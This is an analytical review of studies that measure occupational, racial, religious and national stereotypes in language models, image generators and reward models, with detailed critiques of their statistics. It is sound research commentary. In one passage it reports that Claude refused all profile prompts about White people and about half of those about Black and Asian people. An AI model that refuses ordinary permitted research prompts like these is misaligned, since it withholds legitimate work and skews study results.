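The survey only weakly supports using labour statistics as the standard. Ko and colleagues asked 58 people to choose the least objectionable answer to questions such as which job is more suitable for a man, a carpenter or a designer. People chose "not sure" only 25.5% of the time. They had to answer quickly, and every question compared a job with fewer women to one with more. Someone who followed stereotypes would have produced much the same slope as someone who wanted the answers to match the workforce.

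Fact-based criteria also depend on how researchers assemble the facts. Ko and colleagues combine janitors with maids and housekeepers, and put women at 58% of cleaners. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of image generators, combines the same two groups and gets 46%. Under a majority rule, "cleaner" is female-typed in one study and male-typed in the other. The difference doesn't change the conclusion here, because the generators depicted only 8–20% of cleaners as women, which is below both figures.

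### Separating a shift from exaggeration

A model can have too many women in every job, or it can make male-dominated jobs more male and female-dominated jobs more female. Regression separates these patterns by fitting a line through the jobs:

model's share of women = 50 + shift + slope × (workforce share − 50)

The table shows five imaginary models and three jobs, with all shares given as percentages. The *shift* is how far the model's share of women exceeds 50% in a job whose workforce is half women. The *slope* is how much the model's share of women rises when the workforce share rises by one point.

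| Model | Job with 20% women | Job with 50% women | Job with 80% women | Shift | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the workforce | 20 | 50 | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| Adds women everywhere | 30 | 60 | 90 | +10 | 1 |
| Exaggerates | 5 | 50 | 95 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Does both | 16 | 55 | 94 | +5 | 1.3 |
| Reduces the differences | 35 | 50 | 65 | 0 | 0.5 |

Any slope above 0 shows conformity, and a slope above 1 also shows exaggeration. The last model's jobs are less segregated than real ones, but most workers in the male-typed job are still men and most in the female-typed job are still women.

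A straight line can predict impossible shares, such as 105% women. Kay and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

ln(*m*/(1 − *m*)) = α + β(*w* − 0.5)

Here *m* is the share of women in the images and *w* the share in the workforce, both between 0 and 1. The left side is the log odds that an image shows a woman. The intercept α is the shift, and β sets the steepness of the curve. Kay and colleagues estimated α at −0.26, so a job with 50% women would have about 44% women in its images (they round this to 45%). An S-curve fitted the data better than a curve without exaggeration, but the evidence was fairly weak (*p* = 0.06).

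### Forty-one jobs and four models

Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues applied this method to language models in *Generating the Modal Worker* (2026). They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, Mistral-medium and DeepSeek V3.1 for profiles of American workers in 41 jobs, including each worker's gender and ethnicity, and compared the results with the 2023 American workforce. They report more than 1.5 million profiles, but their stated design of 1,000 profiles per job from DeepSeek and 10,000 from each of the other three models gives about 1.27 million.

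Most of the models gave nearly every worker in a typical job the same gender. In the median job, the more common gender accounted for 100% of the profiles from DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% from GPT-4 and 89% from Gemini. The average entropy was between 0.15 and 0.45 bits, compared with 0.66 in the workforce. Guessing the most likely gender for each worker would produce this pattern.

The majority gender in the profiles matched the real one in 137 of the 164 combinations of job and model, and was the opposite in the other 27. Under a key based on workforce majorities, that is a conformity rate of 84%, or a ratio of about 5 to 1. This rate counts combinations rather than profiles, so a perfect copy of the workforce would score 100%. The models scored lower than that, although most of them made the typical job far more segregated than it really is.

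Twenty of the 27 reversals put women in the majority in a male-dominated job. All four models made most chefs women, although only 23% of real chefs are women. Gemini had the most reversals, with ten. It made 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers women, compared with 20% and 15% in the workforce. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that efforts to increase diversity overcorrected. That is plausible, but their source on Gemini is Google's account of its image generator, which isn't direct evidence about the text model.

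The models don't exaggerate every real difference between men and women. In the jobs with enough data to compare, American men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women. The median pay gap was zero in three of the models' outputs and $750 in Gemini's.

### A puzzle in the gender results

Van der Linden and colleagues estimate the shift at the median job, where 36% of workers are women. They report a shift of −6.1 points for the four models combined, meaning too few women, but three of the four have positive shifts when analysed separately.

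The likely explanation is the type of regression. The main results come from *robust* regression, which gives less weight to jobs far from the fitted curve. The appendix also reports ordinary regressions, and converting their intercepts into percentages gives different shifts:

| Model | Shift, robust regression | Shift, ordinary regression | Steepness (β), ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|
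| GPT-4 | +10.7 | about +11 | 10.1 |
| Mistral | +6.9 | about +10 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek | +9.1 | about +10 | 11.5 |
| Gemini | −7.6 | about +1 | 4.7 |

Gemini's shift is negative only in the robust regression. Its many reversed jobs lie far from the curve, so that method probably gives less weight to the jobs in which Gemini added the most women. The same thing may have happened in the pooled analysis. None of the ordinary estimates is clearly different from zero, because there are only 41 jobs. The published *p*-values don't help here, since they test the model's share at the median job against 50%, not 36%.

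The evidence for exaggeration is stronger. A model that matched the workforce would have a β of roughly 5 for women. GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek had about twice that, while Gemini was close to 5.

Van der Linden and colleagues also convert β into a slope on the percentage scale, where 1 means a match with the workforce. The pooled slope for women is 1.17, which they class as a small exaggeration. This label probably understates the effect, because their figures look like average slopes over most of the range of jobs, and a model's share of women can't rise by more than 100 points. If the jobs run from 5% to 90% women, even a model that went from no women to all women would have an average slope of only 1.18.

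### Hispanic housekeepers and missing Black workers

For race and ethnicity, the models' errors were larger:

| Group | Average gap across jobs (points) | Gap at the median job (points) |
|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 |

Housekeepers are the clearest case of a stereotype. The share of Hispanic housekeepers was about 48 points too high across all four models, and Gemini made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic. These profiles are biased whether they are compared with parity or with the workforce, and they match a common stereotype of Hispanic people in low-status service work. Other large errors are harder to call stereotypical. DeepSeek's share of Asian librarians was 82 points too high, which doesn't match any well-known belief about librarians.

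The two columns differ because a few extreme jobs can dominate an average that counts every job equally. Suppose a group makes up 4% of workers in each of five jobs, and a model leaves the group out of four jobs and gives it 90% of the fifth. The average gap is +14 points, but the gap in the median job is −4. Something like this happened with Asian workers. The Asian share of Mistral's biologists was 87 points too high, yet at the median job Mistral, GPT-4 and DeepSeek all had slightly too few Asian workers. Only Gemini had too many at the median job, by 12.6 points.

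Some of the shortfall in White workers arises because the labour statistics and the models label people differently. In the statistics, Hispanic workers can also count as White, Black or Asian, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The models gave fewer than 1% of workers more than one label. A worker whom a model labels only "Hispanic" is therefore left out of the White total, while a similar real worker might be counted in both groups. The four average gaps add up to −11 points, which roughly indicates the size of this effect. The difference in labelling can't explain most of the White shortfall or the excess of Hispanic housekeepers.

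The models' profiles included almost no Black workers in many jobs. At the median job, about 11% of real workers are Black, compared with 0.3% on the models' fitted curve. The exceptions were a few stereotyped jobs, such as security guards and bus drivers in GPT-4's profiles.

On the percentage scale, the slope for Black workers is only 0.11, which would normally mean that the models reduced the differences between jobs. That reading is misleading here. If a group makes up 5%, 10% and 15% of three jobs and a model gives it 0%, 0% and 1%, the slope is 0.1. It is low because the model has removed nearly everyone from the group, which leaves little to vary, and not because the model has balanced the jobs. Van der Linden and colleagues recognise this and call the pattern near-erasure.

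The scale also matters. In log odds, the curve for Black workers has a β of 21.2, the steepest of any group. A curve that matched the workforce would have a β of about 10 near the median job. So the odds that a worker is Black rise about twice as fast across jobs as they do in reality, but they start so low that the percentages barely change. A slope therefore needs to be reported together with the shift.

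### Do models follow beliefs instead?

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, women are 48% of scientists in the labour data but only 1–18% of those in the generated images. This gap doesn't settle whether the image generators learned the belief that scientists are men or the labour statistics, because a generator that learned the statistics but always chose the more likely gender would also turn a 52% majority of men into 100%.

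An older test compared beliefs and statistics more directly. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023), Kotek, Dockum and Sun gave four models ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. They used 15 pairs of jobs, swapped the pronoun and the order of the jobs, and asked each question three times. They used Kendall's tau to compare how often the models chose each job against human ratings and against labour statistics.

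| Pronoun | Tau with human ratings | Tau with labour statistics |
|---|---|---|
| "he" | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| "she" | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The models' choices were closer to the ratings for both pronouns, but the difference for "she" is tiny. The test also favours the ratings, because Kotek and colleagues used ratings to select the jobs and always paired a male-typed job with a female-typed one. Chen and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in stories, but they used the same ratings, so the studies are not fully independent.

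Kotek and colleagues found exaggeration for women but not for men. With "she", the models chose female-typed jobs more often, and male-typed jobs less often, than either benchmark predicted. The stereotype mattered mainly when the sentence left the answer open. When names made the answer clear, as in "Mary, the doctor", the models were right 97% to 99% of the time, even if the answer went against the stereotype.

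Kotek and colleagues respond to the objection that models merely reflect society. They argue that women are scarce in some professions because of historical barriers, and that repeating this pattern can help sustain it. Their argument is about what models should do, so it holds whether the models learned from beliefs or from the workforce.

### Debiasing with labour statistics

If a model's outputs don't match the actual workforce, developers could use labour statistics to correct it. *Unboxing Occupational Bias* (Gorti, Chadha and Gaur, 2024) reports that adding 32 examples based on such data to the prompt reduced bias by 65% on average. On the paper's bias score, Llama 3.1 fell from 1.28 to 0.05 and GPT-4o from 0.87 to 0.40.

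This score rewards a model for not inferring a job from a person's identity, rather than for matching the workforce. One question asks for the best job for a white Jewish woman, with the options teacher, lawyer, model and "cannot determine", which counts as the right answer. Avoiding such inferences may well be desirable, but a model that always declined to answer would get a perfect score without matching any labour statistic.

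The examples are sentences such as "The Indian man works as a teacher" and also contain no workforce shares. They come with an instruction to avoid stereotypes, which alone might have caused much of the improvement. The task format changed too, from multiple-choice questions in the tests without examples to sentence completion in the prompts with examples.

Some of the scores are hard to reconcile with the models' answers. Without examples, GPT-4o mini chose "cannot determine" about 90% of the time, yet its reported score is 0.93. The formula multiplies by the share of wrong answers, here about 0.1, and would give a slightly negative score. The 65% figure is therefore poor evidence that labour statistics can debias a model.

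Even if a method made outputs match the workforce, most stereotype conformity would remain. In the earlier example of exaggerated stories, where women were 5% of engineers and 98% of nurses, matching the workforce cuts the average deviation from 12.5 points to zero but lowers the conformity rate only from 96.5% to 84%. If a model overrepresents women, matching the workforce can increase conformity. For example, if 60 of 100 engineers and 99 of 100 nurses are women, the conformity rate is 69.5%, and matching the workforce raises it to 84%.

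## Race, religion and nationality

Most of the conformity scores so far are for gender, which is the easiest case, and the method behind them doesn't work for race, religion or nationality. For gender, the stereotype key labels each job male or female, so a man or woman who doesn't fit one label fits the other, and an even split gives a conformity rate of 50%.

Suppose a stereotype key assigns housekeeping to Hispanic workers, and 40 of the 100 housekeepers in a model's outputs are Hispanic. If the key has four groups, an even split would be 25%, so the outputs lean toward the stereotype, and the neutral conformity ratio is 1 to 3. The same 40% would lean against the stereotype if there were only two groups, because an even split would then be 50%. The other 60 housekeepers count as counter-stereotypical even if they are all Black women, whom Americans have also long stereotyped as domestic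 workers.

A key is also harder to make. White workers are the majority in nearly every American occupation, so a majority rule would type almost every job as White. Researchers could instead look for over-representation, for example by typing a job as Asian if its Asian share is at least twice the average. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational table has no figures for religion. Human ratings could fill this gap. Researchers have published gender ratings for hundreds of jobs, but similar ratings for race and religion seem to be scarce.

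Many stereotypes about these groups have no simple opposite. One StereoSet item begins "My professor is a Hispanic man." The stereotypical continuation says that he came to the country illegally, and the anti-stereotypical one says that he is a legal citizen. The anti-stereotypical continuation denies the stereotype but is still about his immigration status. The only other option is an unrelated sentence about a bruised knee.

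The key changes from country to country. Christians are the majority in the United States and a small minority in India, where a key would also have to cover caste.

### Measuring differences between groups

One way to avoid these problems is to measure how differently a model portrays each group, which requires no key. Wang and colleagues did this with the invented profiles described earlier. The prompts either stated the person's group or gave only a name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Command R+ generated the profiles, each a 200-word description followed by a list of attributes such as religion, politics and occupation. Each ethnic group and generation had 50 profiles per type of prompt. Men and women had 50 each when the prompt stated the gender and 500 each when it gave a name.

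The study gives each attribute two scores. For the stereotype score, Wang and colleagues compare the attribute's distribution between groups using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (*JS*), which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. They find the largest divergence between any two genders, any two ethnic groups and any two generations, and average the three:

Stereotype score = (max *JS*(gender) + max *JS*(ethnic group) + max *JS*(generation))/3

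The deviation score is the share of comparisons with US survey data that show a statistically significant difference.

GPT-4o mini's results for politics show that a model can have a low stereotype score and a high deviation score. When the prompt stated the group, the model made almost everyone liberal. The main exception was baby boomers, 18% of whom were conservative, compared with 4% of White and Hispanic people. The largest divergences are 0 for gender, 0.020 for ethnic group and 0.096 for generation, so the stereotype score is 0.039. The deviation score is 0.889 because 32 of the 36 comparisons showed a significant difference. At most 33 could have done so, because three had no survey data.

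The table shows the range of scores across the four models.

| Attribute | Stereotype score, name only | Stereotype score, group stated | Deviation score, name only | Deviation score, group stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.007–0.105 | 0.039–0.598 | 0.806–0.917 | 0.694–0.889 |
| Religion | 0.279–0.470 | 0.449–0.701 | 0.250–0.542 | 0.264–0.431 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.034–0.182 | 0.316–0.626 | 0.917 | 0.792–0.917 |
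| Social class | 0.036–0.088 | 0.061–0.573 | 0.583–0.944 | 0.861–0.972 |

Stating the group raised the stereotype score for every attribute in every model. But Claude's scores in this condition are hard to interpret because it refused all the prompts about White people and roughly half of those about Black and Asian people.

In the name-only texts, all four models described far too many people in every group as gay or bisexual, so sexual orientation has high deviation scores and low stereotype scores. Religion has the highest stereotype scores, but this isn't necessarily a fault, because real ethnic groups and generations differ in religion. Even a model that matched the population perfectly would have a stereotype score above zero.

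The deviation score doesn't measure the size of a difference, and it depends on the number of texts. GPT-4o mini described 2% of people with men's names and 2% of people with typically White names as Buddhist, compared with about 1% of both groups in the survey data. The gap counts as a deviation for men, who had 500 texts, but not for White people, who had 50.

### Jobs by ethnic group

Wang and colleagues don't calculate either score for occupations, but they list the most common ones. These are GPT-4o mini's:

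| Group | Group stated | Name only |
|---|---|---|
| White | software engineer 30%, marketing manager 28% | social worker 44%, community organizer 16% |
| Black | community organizer 64%, social worker 22% | community organizer 26%, social worker 22%, graphic designer 22% |
| Hispanic | community organizer 48%, community health worker 20% | graphic designer 28%, community organizer 20%, social worker 20% |
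| Asian | software engineer 92%, graphic designer 4% | social worker 26%, teacher 22% |

The Asian software engineers fit a familiar stereotype, but their share fell to 6% when the prompt gave only a name. It is less clear whether Americans stereotype Black people as community organizers. The model may have learned this link from text about activism, or post-training may have favoured admirable jobs for minorities. Without a key listing the stereotypes people hold, the percentages can't show whether the link conforms to one.

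When given typically White names, the four models made 72% to 82% of the people Jewish, and Llama made 24% of them rabbis. When the prompt specified that the person was White, GPT-4o mini made everyone Christian. The choice of names probably explains the difference. Wang and colleagues used New York City birth data to find the names most specific to each ethnic group, and the most distinctively White names there may be common in Jewish families. The models may have correctly identified the names as Jewish, but the result still raises their stereotype scores for religion.

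"Stereotype bias" in this sense doesn't require a socially held stereotype, because the differences between groups may come from real differences in the population or a quirk of the names. The score can also miss stereotypes. If a model made 90% of Asian characters and 90% of all other characters software engineers, the divergence would be zero, although the Asian characters would still fit the stereotype.

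### Opposite leans that cancel out

A key shows which way a model leans, but averaging over kinds of stereotype can hide this again. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found this in reward models. During reinforcement learning from human feedback, people can't judge every answer, so developers train a reward model to predict their judgements and score answers automatically. If the reward model scores stereotypical answers higher, training may make them more common.

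Ghazaryan and Dönmez took 2,123 StereoSet items with follow-up sentences and checked whether each reward model scored the stereotypical or the anti-stereotypical sentence higher. They report log-odds, which the table converts into counts for Skywork-8B, a widely downloaded model. The last column compares the number of stereotypical choices with half the number of pairs.

| Kind of stereotype | Pairs | Stereotype preferred | Conformity rate | Difference from half |
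|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 154 | 63.6% | +33 |
| Profession | 827 | 478 | 57.8% | +64.5 |
| Race | 976 | 418 | 42.8% | −70 |
| Religion | 78 | 31 | 39.7% | −8 |
| All | 2,123 | 1,081 | 50.9% | +19.5 |

The model preferred the stereotype in 97.5 more pairs than half for gender and profession combined, and in 78 fewer than half for race and religion combined. These leans mostly cancel out, so the overall rate is within one point of the 50% ideal. The log-odds are ln(1,042/1,081) = −0.037, where zero means no lean. The average absolute difference from 50% is 8.3 points.

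The overall score also depends on how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains. With twice as many race pairs and the same preferences, Skywork-8B's conformity rate would be 48.4%, and the model would seem to lean slightly against stereotypes.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez analysed four other reward models in depth. Their log-odds correspond to these conformity rates:

| Reward model | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion | All |
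|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | 67% | 61% | 46% | 46% | 54% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 63% | 61% | 44% | 44% | 53% |
| InternLM2-7B | 52% | 48% | 33% | 33% | 41% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 64% | 60% | 50% | 42% | 55% |

The evidence on religion is weak. There are only 78 pairs, and the interval clearly excludes 50% for just one of the five models. The lean against racial stereotypes isn't universal. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, seven leaned toward racial stereotypes and seven leaned against them. The seven that leaned against them had the highest scores among the 13 models with published results on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. On gender, 12 of the 16 significantly preferred the stereotype and none significantly preferred the reverse.

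Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that the human preference data used in training reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not gender and occupational ones. That is plausible, but the sentences may also differ in hostility. A reward model that penalises hostile text could score down "He came here illegally" for its tone but not a mild stereotype about a nurse. The dataset is another reason for caution, since every StereoSet follow-up item sampled in the 2021 audit had at least one fault.

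A model with a low conformity rate can also score incoherent text too highly. InternLM2-7B scored the *unrelated* sentence above the stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. But when Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to the prompt to continue the text, the model usually scored the coherent sentence higher, and its overall conformity rate rose from 41% to 55%. The study didn't test whether training with any of these reward models changes what a language model writes.

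### Finding associations in stories

StereoSet can only test for the stereotypes its American crowdworkers thought of. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) instead searches models' stories for attributes that occur together unusually often. Most of the team works at Giskard AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems and so has a commercial interest in finding problems. The company has released the data and code.

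Each prompt sets one attribute of the main character, such as "Jewish" or "low income", and a situation, such as going to a job interview. Combining 79 attribute values with 36 situations gives 2,844 prompts. Native speakers translated them into ten languages, and each of 23 models answered every prompt once in each language, which produced about 654,000 stories. Three language models, two of which had also written stories for the study, then labeled each story with the character's religion, region of origin, type of job and 16 other attributes, which did not include race. They used the label "unknown" if the text gave no evidence for an attribute.

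The search for associations has two steps. For each model, a statistical test first checks whether one attribute depends on another, such as whether the characters' religion varies with the income set in the prompt. If the dependence is significant and strong enough, further tests look for the specific pairs behind it. A pair counts as an association if it is significant after a correction for the number of tests and has a *lift* of at least 2:

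lift = *P*(*b* given *a*)/*P*(*b*)

For example, when the prompt asked for a high-income character, the character was Jewish 3.5 times as often as in the stories for all income levels together (a lift of 3.5). This association appeared in 10 of the 23 models.

The method uses the model's own average as the reference, so it needs no key or opposite and works with any number of groups. But the threshold makes associations with common traits hard to detect. If 55% of all characters are women, even a job in which every worker is a woman has a lift of only 1/0.55 = 1.8. In a separate analysis by language without this threshold, men were over-represented in business, finance and law in all ten languages, with a lift of 1.6. The harmful associations in the main list don't include this link, so the list probably understates gender stereotypes compared with stereotypes about smaller groups.

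The prompts also asked for stories that reveal the character's background and suggested details such as ethnicity, religion and immigration status. Ordinary stories mention these details less often and may contain fewer such associations.

### What the human ratings add

Pooling all languages gave 784 associations, and analysing each language separately brought the total to 1,580. Many are harmless, such as the link between farming and living in the countryside. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore asked 247 people in the United Kingdom to judge 50 associations each. Participants rated whether each association "reinforces a harmful stereotype" on a scale from 1 to 5, and said whether the pattern is frequent in real-world data. An association counts as harmful if its median harm rating is at least 4.

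By this standard, 118 of the 784 pooled associations are harmful, Le Jeune and colleagues report in their summary of the study. Each model produced between 20 and 45 of them, and 24 appeared in at least half of the models. These are some of the harmful associations that involve religion or nationality:

| Set in the prompt | Over-represented in the stories | Models (of 23) | Average harm rating |
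|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | from sub-Saharan Africa | 18 | 3.4 |
| From South or Central America | basic education | 14 | 3.3 |
| Christian | basic education | 12 | 4.2 |
| Works in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 3.7 |
| Jewish | works in business, finance or law | 9 | 3.9 |
| Works in science or technology | from southern Asia | 4 | 3.6 |
| From Oceania | basic education | 4 | 4.6 |

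The ratings separate harmful associations from trivial ones without relying on the researchers' own opinions. But they are not a stereotype key, since the link between Oceania and basic education has the highest rating in the table and is hardly a common belief in Britain. The first question combines whether a stereotype exists, whether it is harmful and whether the association reinforces it. The raters gave only opinions about reinforcement, which nobody measured. The second question is arguably closer to a key, because it concerns what people believe about the groups.

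The panel was also 90% White, and each association had about eight ratings, so on average less than one rating per association came from a person who wasn't White. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how members of most of the groups would judge the associations.

### Prompt language and country

About half of the harmful associations in a given model's stories appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. The lists of associations for French, Italian and Dutch were especially similar, even though Dutch belongs to a different language family. Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that models adopt the stereotypes of the culture that a language evokes. This is probably partly right, but each model wrote only 36 stories per attribute value in each language, so an association that exists in all ten languages could easily reach statistical significance in only two.

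The characters' origins varied with the language of the story. When a story gave a region of origin, 84% of characters in Hindi stories were from southern Asia, and 67% in Spanish stories were from Latin America. In English stories, 37% were from Latin America and 33% from North America.

To test whether stereotypes shift too, Le Jeune and colleagues listed minority groups for each language in advance and compared the number of harmful associations about them across languages. The typical model had 2.6 more harmful associations about Latin Americans in English than in the comparison languages, and 1.7 more about people from sub-Saharan Africa in French. Part of this difference may arise because the tests have more chances to find an association for a group that appears in more stories.

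Christians were an exception. The researchers expected fewer harmful associations about them in the seven languages where they treated Christianity as the majority religion, but found more. They suggest that the models associate "Christian" with a particular kind of person, such as a working-class Latin American immigrant in English stories, and that the stereotypes are really about that kind of person. The method can't test this because it examines only two attributes at a time.

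Sun compared languages using Reddit posts originally written in English, Spanish, French or German, with 3,000 posts in each language. The race items compare White and Black people, and the religion items compare Christians and Muslims. Three native speakers had to agree that a post contained a stereotype. The score measures how consistently a model makes the same choice, whether or not that choice is stereotypical.

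| Average over six models | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.257 |
| French | 0.250 | 0.285 | 0.317 |
| Spanish | 0.310 | 0.305 | 0.330 |
| German | 0.285 | 0.323 | 0.350 |
| Canada | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.233 |
| Australia | 0.294 | 0.263 | 0.281 |
| Spain | 0.301 | 0.291 | 0.311 |
| Mexico | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.349 |

Religion has the highest score in every language, but the languages rank differently by topic. Spanish scores highest for gender, and German scores highest for race and religion. Scores also differ between countries that share a language, most of all between Canada and Australia on gender.

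These differences are hard to interpret, partly because the English averages are close to the 0.246 expected from random choices. Opposite leans don't cancel out in Sun's score, although they do in the overall score for reward models. But a high score for religion in German could mean either that the models repeated stereotypes about Muslims or that they consistently rejected them.

The posts differ between languages and countries as well, so a gap between Canada and Australia may reflect what people discuss on each country's forums. Sun acknowledges this and makes no causal claim about language or country. Translating the same items into every language avoids the problem. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes one such test, MBBQ, in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. But a translated stereotype may not exist where people speak the other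 language.

The language of testing may matter less for gender than for nationality. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) measured the strength of the same associations in several languages. In many models, the strength of stereotypes about people from particular regions differed significantly between English and the other languages. There were fewer significant differences for gender stereotypes.

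## Whether one test predicts another

Bias may depend on the task as well as the model, in which case every new use needs a new test. A developer who publishes a single bias score for a model treats bias as a property of the model alone, like its size. If that is right, a model that scores well on a short test should also show little bias when it writes stories or recommends job candidates.

A result can carry over from one task to another in two ways. The scores may be similar, or they may change while the models keep the same ranking, which is all someone needs to choose between them.

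### Short completions and longer texts

Lum and colleagues tested this for gender and occupation. They compared their short test, which uses openings such as "accountant is", with three longer tasks for the same 40 jobs, based on uses that the media often describe:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job
- a persona, or short profile of an imaginary worker, with a name, age and gender
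- a very short paragraph for someone learning English, with many pronouns such as "he" and "she"

They then ranked seven models (three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM) by neutrality, skew and stereotype score. The table shows the rank correlations between the short test and each longer task.

| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
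| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The nine correlations average 0.12. The short test also didn't help identify the least biased model. Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle size scored as least biased on the short test. It was the least biased in three of the nine longer evaluations, as often as a random pick would be. Among all seven models, the one that scored as least biased on the short test was never the least biased in the longer evaluations.

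This evidence is weaker than it looks because the study compares only seven models. With that few, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8. Random picks from seven models would also be wrong all nine times in about a quarter of such studies. And for skew and stereotype, Lum and colleagues count the most *negative* score as the least biased, so a model that made every worker a woman would have the best possible skew. The study gives no reason to trust the short test as a guide to longer texts, but it doesn't rule out a moderate correlation.

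The longer tasks did not predict one another either. Averaged over the three metrics, the correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. This comparison also included GPT-4 and Mixtral, which had no scores on the short test.

Lum and colleagues made three further checks on the Llama 2 models. They compared the tasks job by job and again found little correlation. They looked for near-identical texts among the 10,800 that these models wrote, since repeated copies would distort the shares of men and women, but found plenty of variety. They also tried ten wordings of the short test and ten of each longer task, and the correlations stayed low. The short test's scores varied more between wordings than the longer tasks' scores did. That could explain some of the low correlations, because a test whose scores change with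 its wording can't predict much. But averaging over the ten wordings, which should have reduced this problem, didn't raise the correlations much.

The study's models are now old, and the seven in the main comparison come from only two families. The study covers only men and women, and its prompts imitate real use but do not come from real users.

According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), a 2021 comparison across hundreds of trained models also found no reliable correlation between bias in a model's internal associations and bias in its applications. Tests that closely resemble each other predict each other better. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), results from CrowS-Pairs and RedditBias, another set of sentence pairs, were positively correlated for gender, race and religion when the tests compared groups directly. When they assessed each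 group separately, few correlations were significant, partly because most scores fell between 0 and 0.2, leaving little variation to correlate.

### Rejecting a stereotype and still choosing it

Bai and colleagues began with tests that GPT-4 passed easily. One was BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions. The options for each question are someone from a marginalised group, someone from outside it, and that the answer can't be determined (*Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, 2026). When a question gave too little information, GPT-4 correctly chose the last option 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

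They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models two less direct tests. The first, the Word Association Test, has three steps:

1. The prompt gives two names or labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and a shuffled list of words. Half of the words fit a stereotype of women, such as "wedding", and half fit a stereotype of men, such as "office".
2. The model writes one of the two names after each word.
3. The score is the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype of women, plus the share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype of men, minus 1.

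The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no lean. In one example, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects. It assigned seven to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another example, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", for a score of 1.

The formula can mislead when one name gets most of the words. Suppose the list has seven wedding words and seven office words, and the model writes "Ben" after one office word and "Julia" after the other 13 words. The score is 1/1 + 7/13 − 1 = 0.54, although the model treated those 13 words alike. Dividing by the number of words of each type instead gives 1/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 0.14, which is more reasonable.

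The second test, the Relative Decision Test, examines the same associations by having the model make a decision. The model first writes short profiles of two people, such as a Black and a White job candidate, then recommends one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. The score is the share of decisions that disadvantage the marginalised group, so 50% means the decisions favour neither group overall.

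Across the eight models, both tests showed a significant lean on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The lean was usually stereotypical, but on sexual orientation it favoured gay people. Decisions were less biased than word associations. GPT-4's decisions were also less biased when each concerned only one person. For example, its answer to whether a female student should study science was yes 91% of the time.

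Other researchers have found the same contrast between direct questions and word associations. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but in the association test they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

Bai and colleagues also report that GPT-4's word associations predicted its decisions. When the association score was one point higher, the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. This doesn't contradict the findings of Lum and colleagues, who asked whether a test can rank different models. Bai and colleagues studied one model across many prompts and stereotypes. GPT-4 may well make more biased decisions where its associations are stronger, even if association scores can't show whether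 it is more biased than Claude.

The design also favoured a strong link. Bai and colleagues deliberately matched the content of the two tests, which they acknowledge may make the decisions less realistic. They also put both tests in a single prompt, so GPT-4 made its decision with its earlier word choices in the text. That alone could have made the decision more consistent with those choices.

### Knowing a stereotype or acting on it

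A person who thinks men and women are equally interested in weddings might still write "Julia" next to "wedding" in a word game, because the game allows only two answers and the stereotype is the obvious way to choose between them. The association test may therefore measure knowledge of a stereotype more than a tendency to act on it. Bai and colleagues partly accept this, writing that a model with no such associations isn't necessarily desirable because it might be unable to recognise stereotypes.

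The word "implicit" adds to the confusion. In psychology, an implicit association is relatively automatic, and the Implicit Association Test measures it by how fast people sort words, but the test for models has no time limit. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* suggests calling the test "indirect", since its questions aren't openly about attitudes but it doesn't show that the answers are automatic. Morehouse and colleagues also prefer "direct" and "indirect", because it is unclear whether a model has less control over one kind of answer than the other.

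*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) provides some evidence against the objection. Apsel and Jones ran the association test both with reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and without it. They tested 15 of the stereotypes, ran each 50 times per condition, and divided the results by the number of words of each type.

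| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
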